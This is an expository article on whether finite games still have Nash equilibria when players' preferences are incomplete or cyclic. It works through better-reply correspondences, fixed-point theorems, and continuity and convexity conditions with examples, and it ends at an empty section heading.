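# Existence of Nash equilibrium in finite games when players' preferences are not ordered

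## Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium without utility functions

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player would rather switch while the others keep theirs. Around 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many moves has one. His proof lets players randomise and assumes that each player ranks the results by expected utility, a probability-weighted average of numbers that represent how good the outcomes are. Such numbers exist only for a player who can compare any two outcomes and whose preferences contain no cycles. Some players may not meet one or both of these conditions. In the 1970s economists found that most of the existence result still holds for them, because the proofs need some continuity and some convexity in preferences but do not need a ranking.

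### Finite games and mixed strategies

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. A pure strategy is a definite course of action, such as showing the heads side of a coin.

Matching pennies is the standard example of why pure strategies are not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Two players, Row and Column, each put a coin on the table, heads or tails up. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. If both show heads, Column would do better by switching to tails. Row would then do better by switching to tails too, after which Column would want to switch back to heads, and then so would Row. Each of the four combinations has a player who wants to leave it, so the game has no equilibrium in pure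 strategies.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Let Row show heads with probability p and Column with probability q. The coins then match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

If q is above 1/2, Row's chance of winning rises with p, so Row wants p = 1. If q is below 1/2, Row wants p = 0. At q = 1/2, Row wins half the time whatever p is. Column wants q = 0 when p is above 1/2 and q = 1 when p is below it. At p = 1/2, Column also wins half the time whatever q is. So at p = q = 1/2, neither player can gain by changing strategy. No other pair is an equilibrium. If q were above 1/2, Row would choose p = 1, but Column would then choose q = 0, which contradicts the assumption. The remaining cases fail in the same way.

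Nash treated a player's mixed strategies as the points of a simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two pure strategies, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four, with the pure strategies at the corners. A profile consists of one strategy for each player. In matching pennies, the mixed profiles form a square with coordinates p and q.

A mixed profile produces a lottery over outcomes. Because the players randomise independently, the probability of each combination of pure strategies is the product of the probabilities the players give to those strategies. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the lottery puts 0.18 on two heads, 0.42 on heads for Row and tails for Column, 0.12 on the reverse and 0.28 on two tails. To compare mixed profiles, a player therefore has to compare lotteries. This is easy in matching pennies, where each player either wins or loses and only the chance of winning matters.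 With three or more outcomes, a single probability no longer describes the lottery. Nash used utilities to compare lotteries by their expected payoff, which is linear in each player's own mixture.

### Preferences that no utility function represents

The notation a ≽ b means that a person holds a to be at least as good as b. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives two further relations from this one. The person strictly prefers a to b, written a ≻ b, if a ≽ b but not b ≽ a, and is indifferent between them if both hold. A preference is complete if, for any two options a and b, a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both. It is transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c.

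A utility function u represents a preference ≽ if, for all a and b, a ≽ b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b). Since ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers, any preference that has a utility function must also be complete and transitive. Economists call a preference non-ordered when they do not assume both properties. The term covers incomplete and cyclic preferences, as well as those that are complete and transitive.

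Three flats will do for an example of each.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Floor area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 40 minutes | 50 m² |
| B | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 40 m² |
| C | 1,100 | 25 minutes | 60 m² |

Ann compares flats A, B and C by rent and distance, and prefers one to another only if it is both cheaper and nearer. She prefers B to C because B is better on both. Her preference is incomplete because A is cheaper than B and C but farther away, so she cannot rank it against either.

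Ann does not compare A with B, which is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent between A and B and between A and C, a utility function would have to give all three flats the same number, but she strictly prefers B to C. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences*, an introduction to the subject, illustrates the same distinction with a person who ranks the numbers on either side of 1/2 but does not compare 1/2 with anything.

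Ben looks at all three columns and prefers whichever flat wins on at least two of them. A beats B on rent and floor area, B beats C on rent and the journey, and C beats A on the journey and floor area. Ben can compare any pair, so his preference is complete, but it is cyclic. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

In *On Cores of Weakly Balanced Games Without Ordered Preferences*, Yannelis (1985) gives experiments on apparently non-transitive behaviour as a reason to study games of this kind. Psychologists still disagree about whether those data show real cycles in preference or only inconsistency from one choice to the next. The existence theorems do not depend on the answer, since they also hold for ordered preferences.

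### Better replies and Nash equilibrium

To define equilibrium, we only need to know which strategies each player would prefer to their current one at each profile, which is less information than a utility function provides.

Let x = (x_1, …, x_n) be a strategy profile for n players, and let P_i(x) be the set of player i's strategies that i strictly prefers to x_i when the other players' strategies are held fixed. P_i is player i's better-reply correspondence. A correspondence is a map that assigns a set, possibly empty, to each point. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium when P_i(x) is empty for every player i.

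In matching pennies, when q is above 1/2, Row's better replies to the profile (p, q) are all the probabilities greater than p. When q is below 1/2, they are all those less than p, and when q = 1/2 there are none. Row also has no better reply at p = 1 with q above 1/2, because p can't go any higher, or at p = 0 with q below 1/2, because p can't go any lower. But Column has a better reply at each of those profiles. The only profile at which neither player has a better reply is p = q = 1/2.

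If player i has a utility function, P_i(x) is empty exactly when x_i maximises that function against the others' strategies, which is the condition in Nash's definition of equilibrium. Without completeness, an empty P_i(x) guarantees only that i prefers no other strategy to x_i, not that x_i is at least as good as every other strategy.

Ann and Ben show the difference if each plays a one-player game with the flats as pure strategies. For Ann, P(A) and P(B) are empty and P(C) contains only B, so A and B are both equilibria, though she cannot rank one against the other. For Ben, P(A) = {C}, P(B) = {A} and P(C) = {B}, so no flat is an equilibrium. Whether allowing lotteries over flats gives Ben an equilibrium depends on how he compares those lotteries, which his comparisons of the flats themselves do not determine.

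With a single decision-maker, an option x is a maximal element if P(x) is empty. Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983), in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*, used this definition and extended it to abstract economies, which are games in which the other players' choices can limit a player's permitted strategies. A strategy profile x is an equilibrium of an abstract economy if each player i's strategy is permitted (or, in Yannelis and Prabhakar's version, at least on the boundary of the permitted set) and no permitted strategy lies in P_i(x).

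### Convex sets, compact sets and convex hulls

The existence proofs are geometric. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it. A set in Euclidean space (the line, the plane and their higher-dimensional analogues) is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact only if it includes its endpoints. Simplices and their products, such as the square for matching pennies, are both convex and compact.

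The convex hull of a set, written co, consists of all weighted averages of its points. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Suppose a player who now shows heads with probability 0.5 would rather use 0.2 or 0.8, but no other probability. The convex hull of these two better replies is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which contains the current strategy, 0.5. Yannelis and Prabhakar exclude such cases by assuming that player i's current strategy, x_i, never lies in co P_i(x), the convex hull of the player's better replies. Expected-utility preferences always satisfy this assumption, because an average of strategies that each yield more than x_i also yields more than x_i, and so cannot be x_i.

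A correspondence can also be drawn as a graph. If a person chooses a number from 0 to 1 and prefers larger numbers, P(x) contains every number greater than x, up to and including 1. The graph shows P(x) as a vertical segment above x on the horizontal axis, and together the segments fill the triangle above the diagonal. P(1) is empty, so 1 is a maximal element.

HET Website changes one comparison in this example, so that the person prefers 0 to 1. The person still prefers larger numbers among those below 1, and prefers 1 to every number strictly between 0 and 1. P(1) now contains 0, so every strip has something in it and there is no maximal element. The preference is cyclic, since 1/2 beats 0, 1 beats 1/2 and 0 beats 1, but the cycle alone does not explain the failure. The failure comes from a jump at 1, where the person prefers 0 to 1 but not to 0.999 or any other number just below 1. The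 existence theorems exclude such jumps by requiring some form of continuity.

"Finite" has two meanings in this literature. In Nash's sense, a finite game has finitely many players with finitely many pure strategies each, and the players use mixed strategies. Many later theorems assume only finitely many players, each with a compact convex set of strategies in Euclidean space, such as a range of prices or quantities. These theorems also cover finite games in Nash's sense, because each player's mixed strategies form a compact convex set. *Variational Reformulation of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Non-ordered Preferences* (2023) contains a recent result for games in the second sense. Its strategy sets are non-empty, compact and convex, and its preferences may be incomplete and non-transitive as long as they are continuous and convex and no player prefers anything to itself. For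 a game in Nash's sense, one has to check these conditions on the players' preferences over lotteries, because knowing how players compare sure outcomes is not enough.

### Brouwer's fixed-point theorem

Most of the existence proofs rely, directly or indirectly, on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let f be a continuous function from X to X. Then f has a fixed point, meaning that f(x) = x for some x in X.

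On the interval [0, 1], a graph shows why a fixed point exists. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it. Because f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem applied to f(x) − x shows that the graph meets the diagonal at some point, where f(x) = x. This argument does not carry over to two or more dimensions, where the proof is harder.

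Each hypothesis is necessary for the theorem as a whole:

- Without continuity, let f(x) = 1 for x up to 1/2 and f(x) = 0 beyond it. The graph jumps over the diagonal.
- Without the endpoints, f(x) = x/2 moves every number strictly between 0 and 1, and its only candidate for a fixed point, 0, is missing.
- Without boundedness, f(x) = x + 1 moves every number on the line.
- Without convexity, rotate a circle (the curve alone, without its interior) by a quarter turn. Every point moves.

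To apply the theorem to a game, we need a continuous function on the set of profiles whose fixed points we can use to learn about equilibria. Finding one is fairly easy with expected payoffs, but it is the main difficulty when we have only the sets P_i(x).

### From Nash to Mas-Colell

The first proof, in Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, is about a page long. It uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from functions to correspondences. Debreu (1975) traced Kakutani's theorem back to a lemma John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth, and credited Nash with first applying the theorem to a problem of social equilibrium. In 1951 Nash gave a second proof directly from Brouwer's theorem, using a continuous function that shifts each player's probabilities towards pure strategies with a higher payoff, so that its only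 fixed points are equilibria.

In 1952, the economist Gérard Debreu extended the result to social systems in which the actions of others restrict what each agent can do. His *A social equilibrium existence theorem* still assumes that each agent's preferences give a "complete ordering of the outcomes". Kenneth Arrow and Debreu then used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

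The ordering assumption was first relaxed for a single decision-maker. In 1971 Hugo Sonnenschein showed that a consumer without transitive preferences can still have a maximal element in a compact convex set. Three years later Andreu Mas-Colell proved that a market equilibrium requires neither complete nor transitive preferences. HET Website lists several earlier authors, beginning with Robert Aumann in 1962, who had worked without completeness, often by assuming an infinite number of agents, which Mas-Colell did not need to do. Florenzano (2009), in *Two lemmas that changed general equilibrium theory*, therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that all previous existence results had assumed both properties.

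Mas-Colell's argument was complicated. In 1975 David Gale and Mas-Colell published a much shorter one based on a fixed-point theorem for correspondences. That same year, Wayne Shafer and Sonnenschein proved that games and abstract economies have equilibria even when preferences are not ordered.

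## Nash's best-reply argument and the steps that need an ordering

Nash's first existence proof uses best replies, the strategies that do at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies. A profile is an equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. A player can have more than one best reply to the same profile, so the map from profiles to best replies is a correspondence, and the proof requires Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's. Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting it.

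### Kakutani's theorem

Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let F be a correspondence from X to X with three properties:

- F(x) is non-empty for every x.
- F(x) is convex for every x.
- F has a closed graph: if x_n converges to x, y_n converges to y, and y_n lies in F(x_n) for every n, then y lies in F(x).

Then F has a fixed point, which for a correspondence means a point x that lies in F(x).

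In *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, Kakutani (1941) called the closed-graph property upper semicontinuity. When X is compact and each F(x) is a closed subset of X, this property is equivalent to the modern definition, which requires that for every open set V, the set of points x with F(x) inside V is open. If each F(x) contains a single point, Kakutani's theorem reduces to Brouwer's.

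Kakutani's proof approximates F by continuous functions. When X is a triangle, the proof cuts it into small triangles, picks any point of F(v) at each corner v, and fills in the values between corners linearly. This gives a continuous function from X to X, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. That fixed point is a weighted average of the points picked at the corners of the small triangle containing it.

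We repeat this with finer and finer cuts. Because X is compact, we can choose a subsequence along which the fixed points converge to some x, and the weights and the picked points also converge. The corners around the fixed points converge to x too, so the limits of the picked points lie in F(x) because F has a closed graph. The point x is a weighted average of those limits, and F(x) is convex, so x lies in F(x). The same argument works for a simplex of any dimension, and Kakutani extended it to other compact convex sets by enclosing each one in a simplex.

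Convexity enters only at the last step, but the theorem fails without it. An exercise in Lin's *A Sketch of Nash's Theorem from Fixed Point Theorems* shows why. Two players each choose a number from −1 to 1. The first chooses x and receives (x − y)², and the second chooses y and receives −(x − y)², so the first wants to be far from the second and the second wants to be close to the first. The second player's only best reply is y = x. The first player's best reply is −1 if y is positive, 1 if y is negative, and either −1 or 1 if y = 0. There is no equilibrium in these strategies, because an equilibrium would require y = x, and the first player would then gain by moving away.

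Combining the two replies gives a correspondence on the interval from −1 to 1, with F(x) = {1} for negative x, F(x) = {−1} for positive x, and F(0) = {−1, 1}. Its values are non-empty and its graph is closed, but it has no fixed point. The approximating functions in Kakutani's proof do have fixed points, and these converge to 0, which is the average of −1 and 1 but does not lie in F(0). Both players have continuous utility functions, so an ordering alone does not guarantee that best-reply sets are convex.

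### The standard proof

Let x_{−i} be the strategies in profile x of everyone except player i, and let B_i(x_{−i}) be player i's best replies to them. Let B(x) be the set of profiles that consist of one best reply to x for each player. Nash wrote that the profiles in B(x) "counter" x, and defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself. In matching pennies, with each strategy written as the probability of heads, only (0, 0) counters (0.7, 0.4), because Row wants to match Column, who mostly shows tails, and Column wants to mismatch Row, who mostly shows heads. Every profile counters (1/2, 1/2), including (1/2, 1/2) itself, so (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

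With expected payoffs u_i, the three properties are easy to check:

- *Non-empty values.* The payoff u_i is continuous in player i's own strategy, and a continuous function attains its maximum on a compact set. Nash's short proof takes this for granted.
- *Convex values.* If two strategies both give the highest possible payoff v, a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ gives λv + (1 − λ)v = v, so the mixture is a best reply too.
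- *Closed graph.* Suppose y_i^n is a best reply to x_{−i}^n for every n, and both sequences converge. Then u_i(y_i^n, x_{−i}^n) ≥ u_i(z_i, x_{−i}^n) for every strategy z_i. Both sides are continuous, so the inequality also holds in the limit.

B(x) is the product of the players' best-reply sets and inherits all three properties from them. By Kakutani's theorem, some x lies in B(x).

The fixed-point step uses nothing about payoffs beyond these properties. *Choice-Nash Equilibria* (Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer, 2002) therefore states the result for players who follow arbitrary choice rules. A choice rule gives a set of acceptable strategies for each x_{−i} and need not come from a preference. If every player's rule has non-empty convex values and a closed graph, there is a profile in which each player's strategy is acceptable given the others'.

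For a player with a non-ordered preference, the natural rule is to accept any strategy to which the player prefers no other. Let M_i(x_{−i}) be the set of these undominated strategies, those y_i for which P_i(y_i, x_{−i}) is empty. If the player has a utility function, M_i equals B_i. Otherwise, we have to check the three properties again.

### Non-emptiness and the closed graph

The usual proof that M_i is non-empty maximises a utility function, so it cannot be used here. A cycle can leave M_i empty, as it did for Ben. If the preference is convex and continuous on a compact convex set, such as the set of mixed strategies, M_i is non-empty, but proving this requires a deeper theorem like the one Yannelis and Prabhakar proved for maximal elements.

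Incomplete preferences cause a different problem if we keep the original definition of a best reply as a strategy at least as good as every other. For Ann, B_i is then empty, while M_i contains flats A and B.

M_i has a closed graph even without an ordering, provided P_i is lower semicontinuous. A strategy y_i belongs to M_i(x_{−i}) exactly when P_i is empty at the profile (y_i, x_{−i}), so the graph of M_i is the set of profiles at which P_i is empty. This set is closed if the profiles at which P_i is non-empty form an open set. Lower semicontinuity means that, for any open set V, the points x at which P_i(x) meets V form an open set. If V is player i's whole strategy set, P_i(x) meets V exactly when P_i(x) is non-empty, so the set of such profiles is open.

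This argument never involves comparing more than two strategies at a time, so it uses neither transitivity nor completeness. It does need some continuity. For example, if someone chooses a number from 0 to 1 and their only preference is for 0 over 1, the undominated numbers are all those below 1, which do not form a closed set.

### How convexity fails

Consider a player who judges strategies by two criteria and has three pure strategies.

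| Pure strategy | First criterion | Second criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

A mixed strategy is worth the average of these values on each criterion, and the player prefers one strategy to another only if it is worth more on both. No strategy is worth more than A, at 3, on the first criterion, or more than B on the second, so the player prefers nothing to either of them. But the equal mixture of A and B is worth (1.5, 1.5), and the player prefers C to it. The set of undominated strategies therefore contains A and B but not the point halfway between them, so it is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

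In the triangle of mixed strategies, the undominated set is the bent path from A to C to B. Payoffs run from (3, 0) to (2, 2) along the edge from A to C, and from (2, 2) to (0, 3) along the edge from C to B. Moving along this path raises one criterion and lowers the other. Any other mixture is worse on both criteria than some strategy on the path.

Replacing this set by its convex hull would satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, but the fixed point might not be an equilibrium. The hull is the whole triangle, so the fixed point could be the equal mixture of A and B, and the player prefers C to that mixture. Using strategies that are at least as good as every other does not help either, since such a strategy would have to be worth (3, 3).

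A complete and transitive ranking avoids all this because of its weak upper sets, where the weak upper set of a strategy z consists of the strategies at least as good as z. Lin proves that best-reply sets are convex by showing that each one is the weak upper set of any best reply b. By transitivity, a strategy at least as good as b is at least as good as every other strategy, so it is a best reply too. Every best reply is also at least as good as b. Best-reply sets are therefore convex if weak upper sets are.

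Lin assumes that weak upper sets are convex. When preferences are ordered, this follows if no strategy lies in the convex hull of the strategies preferred to it. Suppose that a and b are both at least as good as z, but some mixture m of a and b is not. By completeness, the player prefers z to m. By transitivity, the player then also prefers a and b to m. Since m is a mixture of a and b, it lies in the convex hull of the strategies preferred to it, which contradicts the assumption.

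In the example, take a = A, b = B, z = C and m their equal mixture. The player prefers C to m but does not prefer A to m, because (3, 0) is lower than (1.5, 1.5) on the second criterion, so the argument cannot continue. Calling the player indifferent wherever they have no strict preference would make the preference complete but not transitive, because the player would be indifferent between A and C and between A and m while still preferring C to m. The set of undominated strategies would be the same bent path.

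The set of best replies can be convex even when preferences are not transitive. If a preference is complete, the best replies are the strategies that are at least as good as every strategy z. They form the intersection, over all z, of the weak upper sets, where the weak upper set of z contains the strategies at least as good as z. This intersection is convex if each weak upper set is convex. Some cyclic preferences meet this condition, including skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) preferences, which compare two lotteries using a function that is linear in each lottery. Nash's argument works almost unchanged for players with these preferences.

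### Contractible sets in place of convex ones

The bent path from A to C to B is not convex, but it is contractible, which is enough for some fixed-point theorems. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its own points while staying inside the original set. The path can shrink to C because every point can slide along its edge to C. A circle is not contractible, because it would have to break to shrink this way.

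In 1946 Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery replaced the convex values in Kakutani's theorem with acyclic ones. An acyclic set has the same homology as a single point, where homology is an algebraic way of counting pieces and holes. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer order the conditions by generality. Convex sets are star-shaped, star-shaped sets are contractible, and contractible sets are acyclic. A set is star-shaped if some point in it can be joined to every other by a segment inside the set. The bent path is star-shaped, with centre C. McLennan (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, considers the gap between contractible and acyclic sets to be of little concern in economics.

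Debreu based his social equilibrium theorem on the contractible case, so the players' best-reply sets did not have to be convex. In a historical note he called Kakutani's convexity assumptions "irrelevant". That goes too far, because the game on the interval from −1 to 1 shows that one cannot simply drop them.

To use the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem in a game, one has to check:

- *The set of profiles.* Debreu's version requires a contractible polyhedron, and a product of simplices is one. The condition on the shape matters because, as McLennan notes, there are compact contractible sets on which even a continuous function can fail to have a fixed point.
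- *The graph.* It must be closed, as it is when P_i is lower semicontinuous.
- *The undominated sets.* Each player's set must be non-empty and contractible for every choice of strategies by the others. A product of contractible sets is contractible, so we can check one player at a time.

Suppose that C's value in the example depends on a second player, who chooses L with probability q and R otherwise. C is worth (2, 2) against L and (1, 1) against R, so on average it is worth 1 + q on each criterion, while A and B keep their values. If q is below 1/2, C is worth less than the equal mixture of A and B, and the undominated strategies are the mixtures of A and B alone. At q = 1/2, the two criteria add up to 3 for every strategy, so no strategy can be higher than another on both, and the whole triangle is undominated. If q is above 1/2, the undominated set is again the bent path through C. All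 of these sets are contractible, and their graph is closed. If the second player maximises expected utility, the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem gives an equilibrium. (In a game like this, one can also find equilibria by giving the criteria weights and adding them up.)

A remark in *Non-Cooperative Games* concerns the same kind of set. Nash says that one mixed strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. If we read the two criteria as payoffs against an opponent's two pure strategies, this is the preference in the example. Nash states without proof that the undominated strategies form a union of faces of the simplex (here, the edges AC and CB) and that this set is simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point within the set. Simple connectedness is in general weaker than contractibility, since the surface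 of a ball is simply connected but not contractible.

For a general non-ordered preference, the set of undominated strategies need not even be connected. Suppose a player with two pure strategies chooses the probability x of using the second. The player prefers larger probabilities to smaller ones when both are positive, but does not compare 0 with anything. Then P(x), the set of strategies preferred to x, is (x, 1] when 0 < x < 1 and empty when x is 0 or 1. Every P(x) is convex, x never lies in P(x), and the pairs (x, y) with y in P(x) form an open set. Yet the only undominated strategies are 0 and 1, so the undominated set is disconnected and therefore not acyclic.

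A fixed-point theorem can allow some values that are not acyclic. For a correspondence on an n-dimensional ball, *An extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to nonacyclic, set valued functions* allows values with a given kind of hole if the set of points where they occur has low enough dimension. For values that fall into separate pieces, the limit is n − 2. On an interval, this rules out such values entirely, so the two-point value F(0) in the game on the interval from −1 to 1 violates the condition. In a disc, they can occur at isolated points. The paper also gives examples showing that these limits are the best possible. A proof for all continuous, convex preferences therefore cannot rely on the shape of the undominated sets.

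### From best replies to better replies

The sets P_i(x) are much better behaved than the sets of best replies. In the original example, P_i(x) is convex at every mixed strategy, including those where it is empty. For instance, the strategies that the player prefers to the equal mixture of A and B are those worth more than 1.5 on both criteria, and averaging two such strategies gives another. The later existence proofs therefore work with better replies rather than best replies.

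Nash's 1951 proof already moved in this direction. It adds to each pure strategy's current probability the player's gain from switching to that strategy, or zero if there is no gain, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In matching pennies, suppose Row wins when the coins match, and Row shows heads with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.8. Row wins with probability 0.5, and always showing heads would raise this to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. Row's new probability of heads is (0.5 + 0.3)/1.3, or about 0.62. However, the formula requires the size of the gain, which a preference relation alone does not provide.

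Kakutani's theorem does not apply to P_i either. The values of P_i are usually not closed, because the inequalities that define them are strict. For example, if a player prefers larger numbers, P_i(x) contains numbers as close to x as we like but not x itself, so the graph of P_i is not closed. P_i also cannot have a fixed point, because that would be a strategy the player prefers to itself.

But we can use this impossibility to prove by contradiction that P(x) is empty for some x. Suppose a single player has a better reply at every x, and we can choose one, f(x), so that f is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, f(x) = x for some x. That x would lie in P(x), contrary to the assumption that no strategy lies in the convex hull of its better replies. The argument uses convexity and continuity of P, but no ranking of the strategies.

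A further difficulty with several players is that a profile can fail to be an equilibrium when only one player wants to move and the others have no better reply to choose. *An equilibrium existence theorem for a general model without ordered preferences* (Gale and Mas-Colell, 1975) and *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (Shafer and Sonnenschein, 1975) resolve this difficulty in different ways.

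## Open graphs, open lower sections and lower semicontinuity

The argument by contradiction needs a better reply f(x) that varies continuously with x. No such f exists if the set P(x) changes too abruptly, so the existence proofs require P to satisfy a continuity condition. Economists have used three such conditions, which differ in how much of a player's preference must remain after a small change in the situation.

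### The three conditions

Let P assign to each x in a set X a subset P(x) of a set Y. For a single decision-maker, X and Y are the same set. In a game, X is the set of profiles and Y is player i's strategy set. A subset is open if each of its points has a small ball around it whose points all belong to the subset. The ball includes only points of the underlying set, X or Y, so (1/2, 1] is an open subset of [0, 1].

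- *Open graph.* The pairs (x, y) with y in P(x) form an open set. If a player prefers y at x, they also prefer every option close enough to y at every point close enough to x.
- *Open lower sections.* For each y, the points x with y in P(x) form an open set. If a player prefers y at x, they still prefer y itself at every point close enough to x.
- *Lower semicontinuity.* For each open set V, the points x at which P(x) meets V form an open set. If a player prefers y at x, then at nearby points they prefer something close to y, though perhaps not y itself.

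In a game, x contains the player's own current strategy as well as everyone else's, so a nearby point can differ from x in either.

An open graph implies open lower sections. If the graph is open and y lies in P(x), then some ball around (x, y) lies in the graph. This ball contains (x′, y) for every x′ close enough to x, so y lies in P(x′) for every such x′.

Open lower sections in turn imply lower semicontinuity. Yannelis and Prabhakar, who described the relationship between these two conditions as still unknown when they wrote, proved this with one identity. P(x) meets V exactly when some y in V belongs to P(x), so

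{x : P(x) meets V} = the union, over all y in V, of the sets {x : y ∈ P(x)}.

If each set on the right is open, so is their union.

The converse of the last implication is false. In Yannelis and Prabhakar's example, X and Y are both the real line and P(x) = [−x, ∞). A number y belongs to P(x) when x ≥ −y, so the lower section of y is [−y, ∞), which is not open because it contains its endpoint. To check lower semicontinuity, let V be any non-empty open set and let b be its least upper bound, or infinity if V has none. Since V is open, it contains numbers arbitrarily close to b but not b itself, so P(x) meets V exactly when x > −b. The set of such x is open, so P is lower semicontinuous.

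A more familiar example, given in a footnote, is a consumer's budget set. A basket that costs exactly the consumer's income becomes unaffordable after the slightest price rise, so the lower sections are not open. But as long as the consumer has some income, a slightly smaller basket is still affordable, so the budget set is lower semicontinuous in prices.

The correspondence P(x) = [−x, ∞) is not a strict preference, since 1 belongs to P(1). The same gaps exist for strict preferences on [0, 1], even when every P(x) is convex and does not contain x.

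| Preference on [0, 1] | Open graph | Open lower sections | Lower semicontinuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(x) = (x, 1] | yes | yes | yes |
| P(x) = {1} for x < 1, P(1) empty | no | yes | yes |
| P(x) = {(1 + x)/2} for x < 1, P(1) empty | no | no | yes |
| Larger is better, except that 0 beats 1 | no | no | no |

In the second row, the person wants only to be at 1. The number 1 stays preferred as x moves, but 0.999 is never preferred. In the third row, the person always wants to move exactly halfway from x to 1. Each y is preferred at only one x, and a single point is not an open set, but the preferred option moves smoothly with x. The last row is the example from HET Website with no maximal element. It fails all three conditions because it jumps at 1.

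Expected-utility preferences meet all three conditions. Player i prefers y_i at x when u_i(y_i, x_{−i}) > u_i(x), and because u_i is continuous, this strict inequality still holds after small changes in x and y_i. The same reasoning applies to a player who switches only when the new strategy gives a higher value on each of two criteria.

### How much stronger an open graph is

Gale and Mas-Colell, and Shafer and Sonnenschein, assumed an open graph, and Bergstrom, Parks and Rader (1976), in *Preferences Which Have Open Graphs*, asked when a preference has one. Open lower sections are not enough, even if the upper sections P(x) are also open. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanik (2023), in *On Continuity of Separately Convex Preferences and Correspondences*, give an example on [0, 1]. Let P(0) = (0, 1], and for positive x let P(x) contain every number above x except 1 − x. All the upper and lower sections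 are open. The pair (0, 1) belongs to the graph, since 1 lies in P(0), but the pairs (x, 1 − x) with x positive do not, and they approach (0, 1) as x goes to 0. So the graph is not open.

This example depends on the hole at 1 − x, which makes P(x) non-convex when x is small. For consumption bundles with non-negative quantities, Shafer had shown in 1974 that if P has convex values and open sections, its graph is open. Bergstrom and colleagues generalised the result but left open whether it holds on every convex set in Euclidean space. Ghosh and colleagues showed that it does not, with a counterexample on a quarter disc. As x runs from 0 to 1, a point f(x) moves along the curved edge to the corner (1, 0). P(x) is the quarter disc without f(x) when x < 1, and the whole quarter disc when x = 1. Removing one point from the curved edge leaves a convex set, so every value is convex, and all the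 sections are open. But the graph is not open, because (1, 0) belongs to P(1), while f(x) converges to (1, 0) as x approaches 1 and never belongs to P(x) for x < 1.

A straight edge does not allow this, because removing a point from its middle breaks convexity. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if Y is a polyhedron and every P(x) is convex, P has an open graph exactly when it has open lower sections and each P(x) is open along every straight line in Y. A simplex of mixed strategies is a polyhedron, so in a finite game, convex preferences with open lower sections have an open graph exactly when the sets of better replies are open. The example in the second row of the table does not have an open graph because {1} is not open in [0, 1].

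Lower semicontinuity can't replace open lower sections in this theorem. On [0, 1], let P(x) be the set of points a person prefers to x, with P(0) = (0, 1], P(x) = (x, 1) for 0 < x < 1, and P(1) empty. Every value is convex and open in [0, 1], and P is lower semicontinuous because numbers just below 1 remain preferred. But the person prefers 1 only at 0, so the lower section of 1 is {0}, which is not open in [0, 1]. This matters for games because pure strategies are the corners of the simplex, where open lower sections can fail in this way.

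### Upper semicontinuity

Upper semicontinuity, the condition in Kakutani's theorem, is defined like lower semicontinuity, but with "P(x) lies inside V" in place of "P(x) meets V". Lower semicontinuity prevents options in P(x) from disappearing as soon as we move away from x, while upper semicontinuity prevents new options from appearing far from P(x).

Best replies are typically upper but not lower semicontinuous. Lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin give the example of the correspondence that takes x to the numbers z between −1 and 1 that maximise xz. The maximiser is −1 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and every z in [−1, 1] is a maximiser when x = 0. This is Row's best-reply correspondence in matching pennies, rescaled so that x = 2q − 1 and z = 2p − 1, which makes Row's chance of winning (1 + xz)/2. The correspondence is upper semicontinuous because the maximisers for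 x near 0 all lie in [−1, 1], the set of maximisers at 0. But it is not lower semicontinuous, because the points strictly between −1 and 1 are maximisers only when x is exactly 0.

By contrast, Row's better-reply correspondence P_i is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous. It is lower semicontinuous because a strictly better reply remains strictly better after a small enough change in the strategies. Upper semicontinuity fails because Row has no better replies at p = q = 1/2, but some appear as soon as q changes.

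Very few preference correspondences P are both upper and lower semicontinuous. Wilkins (2016), in *MA3486 Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, proves that if P is upper semicontinuous, the points x where P(x) is non-empty form a closed set. Under upper semicontinuity, the points where P(x) lies inside a given open set form an open set. The proof takes the given set to be empty, which shows that the points where P(x) is empty form an open set. If P is lower semicontinuous, the points where P(x) is non-empty form an open set, so with both properties this set is open and closed.

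A set of mixed strategies is connected, so its only subsets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole set. The player would therefore have a better option at every point or at none. A single decision-maker with convex preferences on a compact convex set always has a maximal element if P is lower semicontinuous, so the player cannot have a better option at every point and would have no strict preferences at all.

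### Convex hulls and intersections

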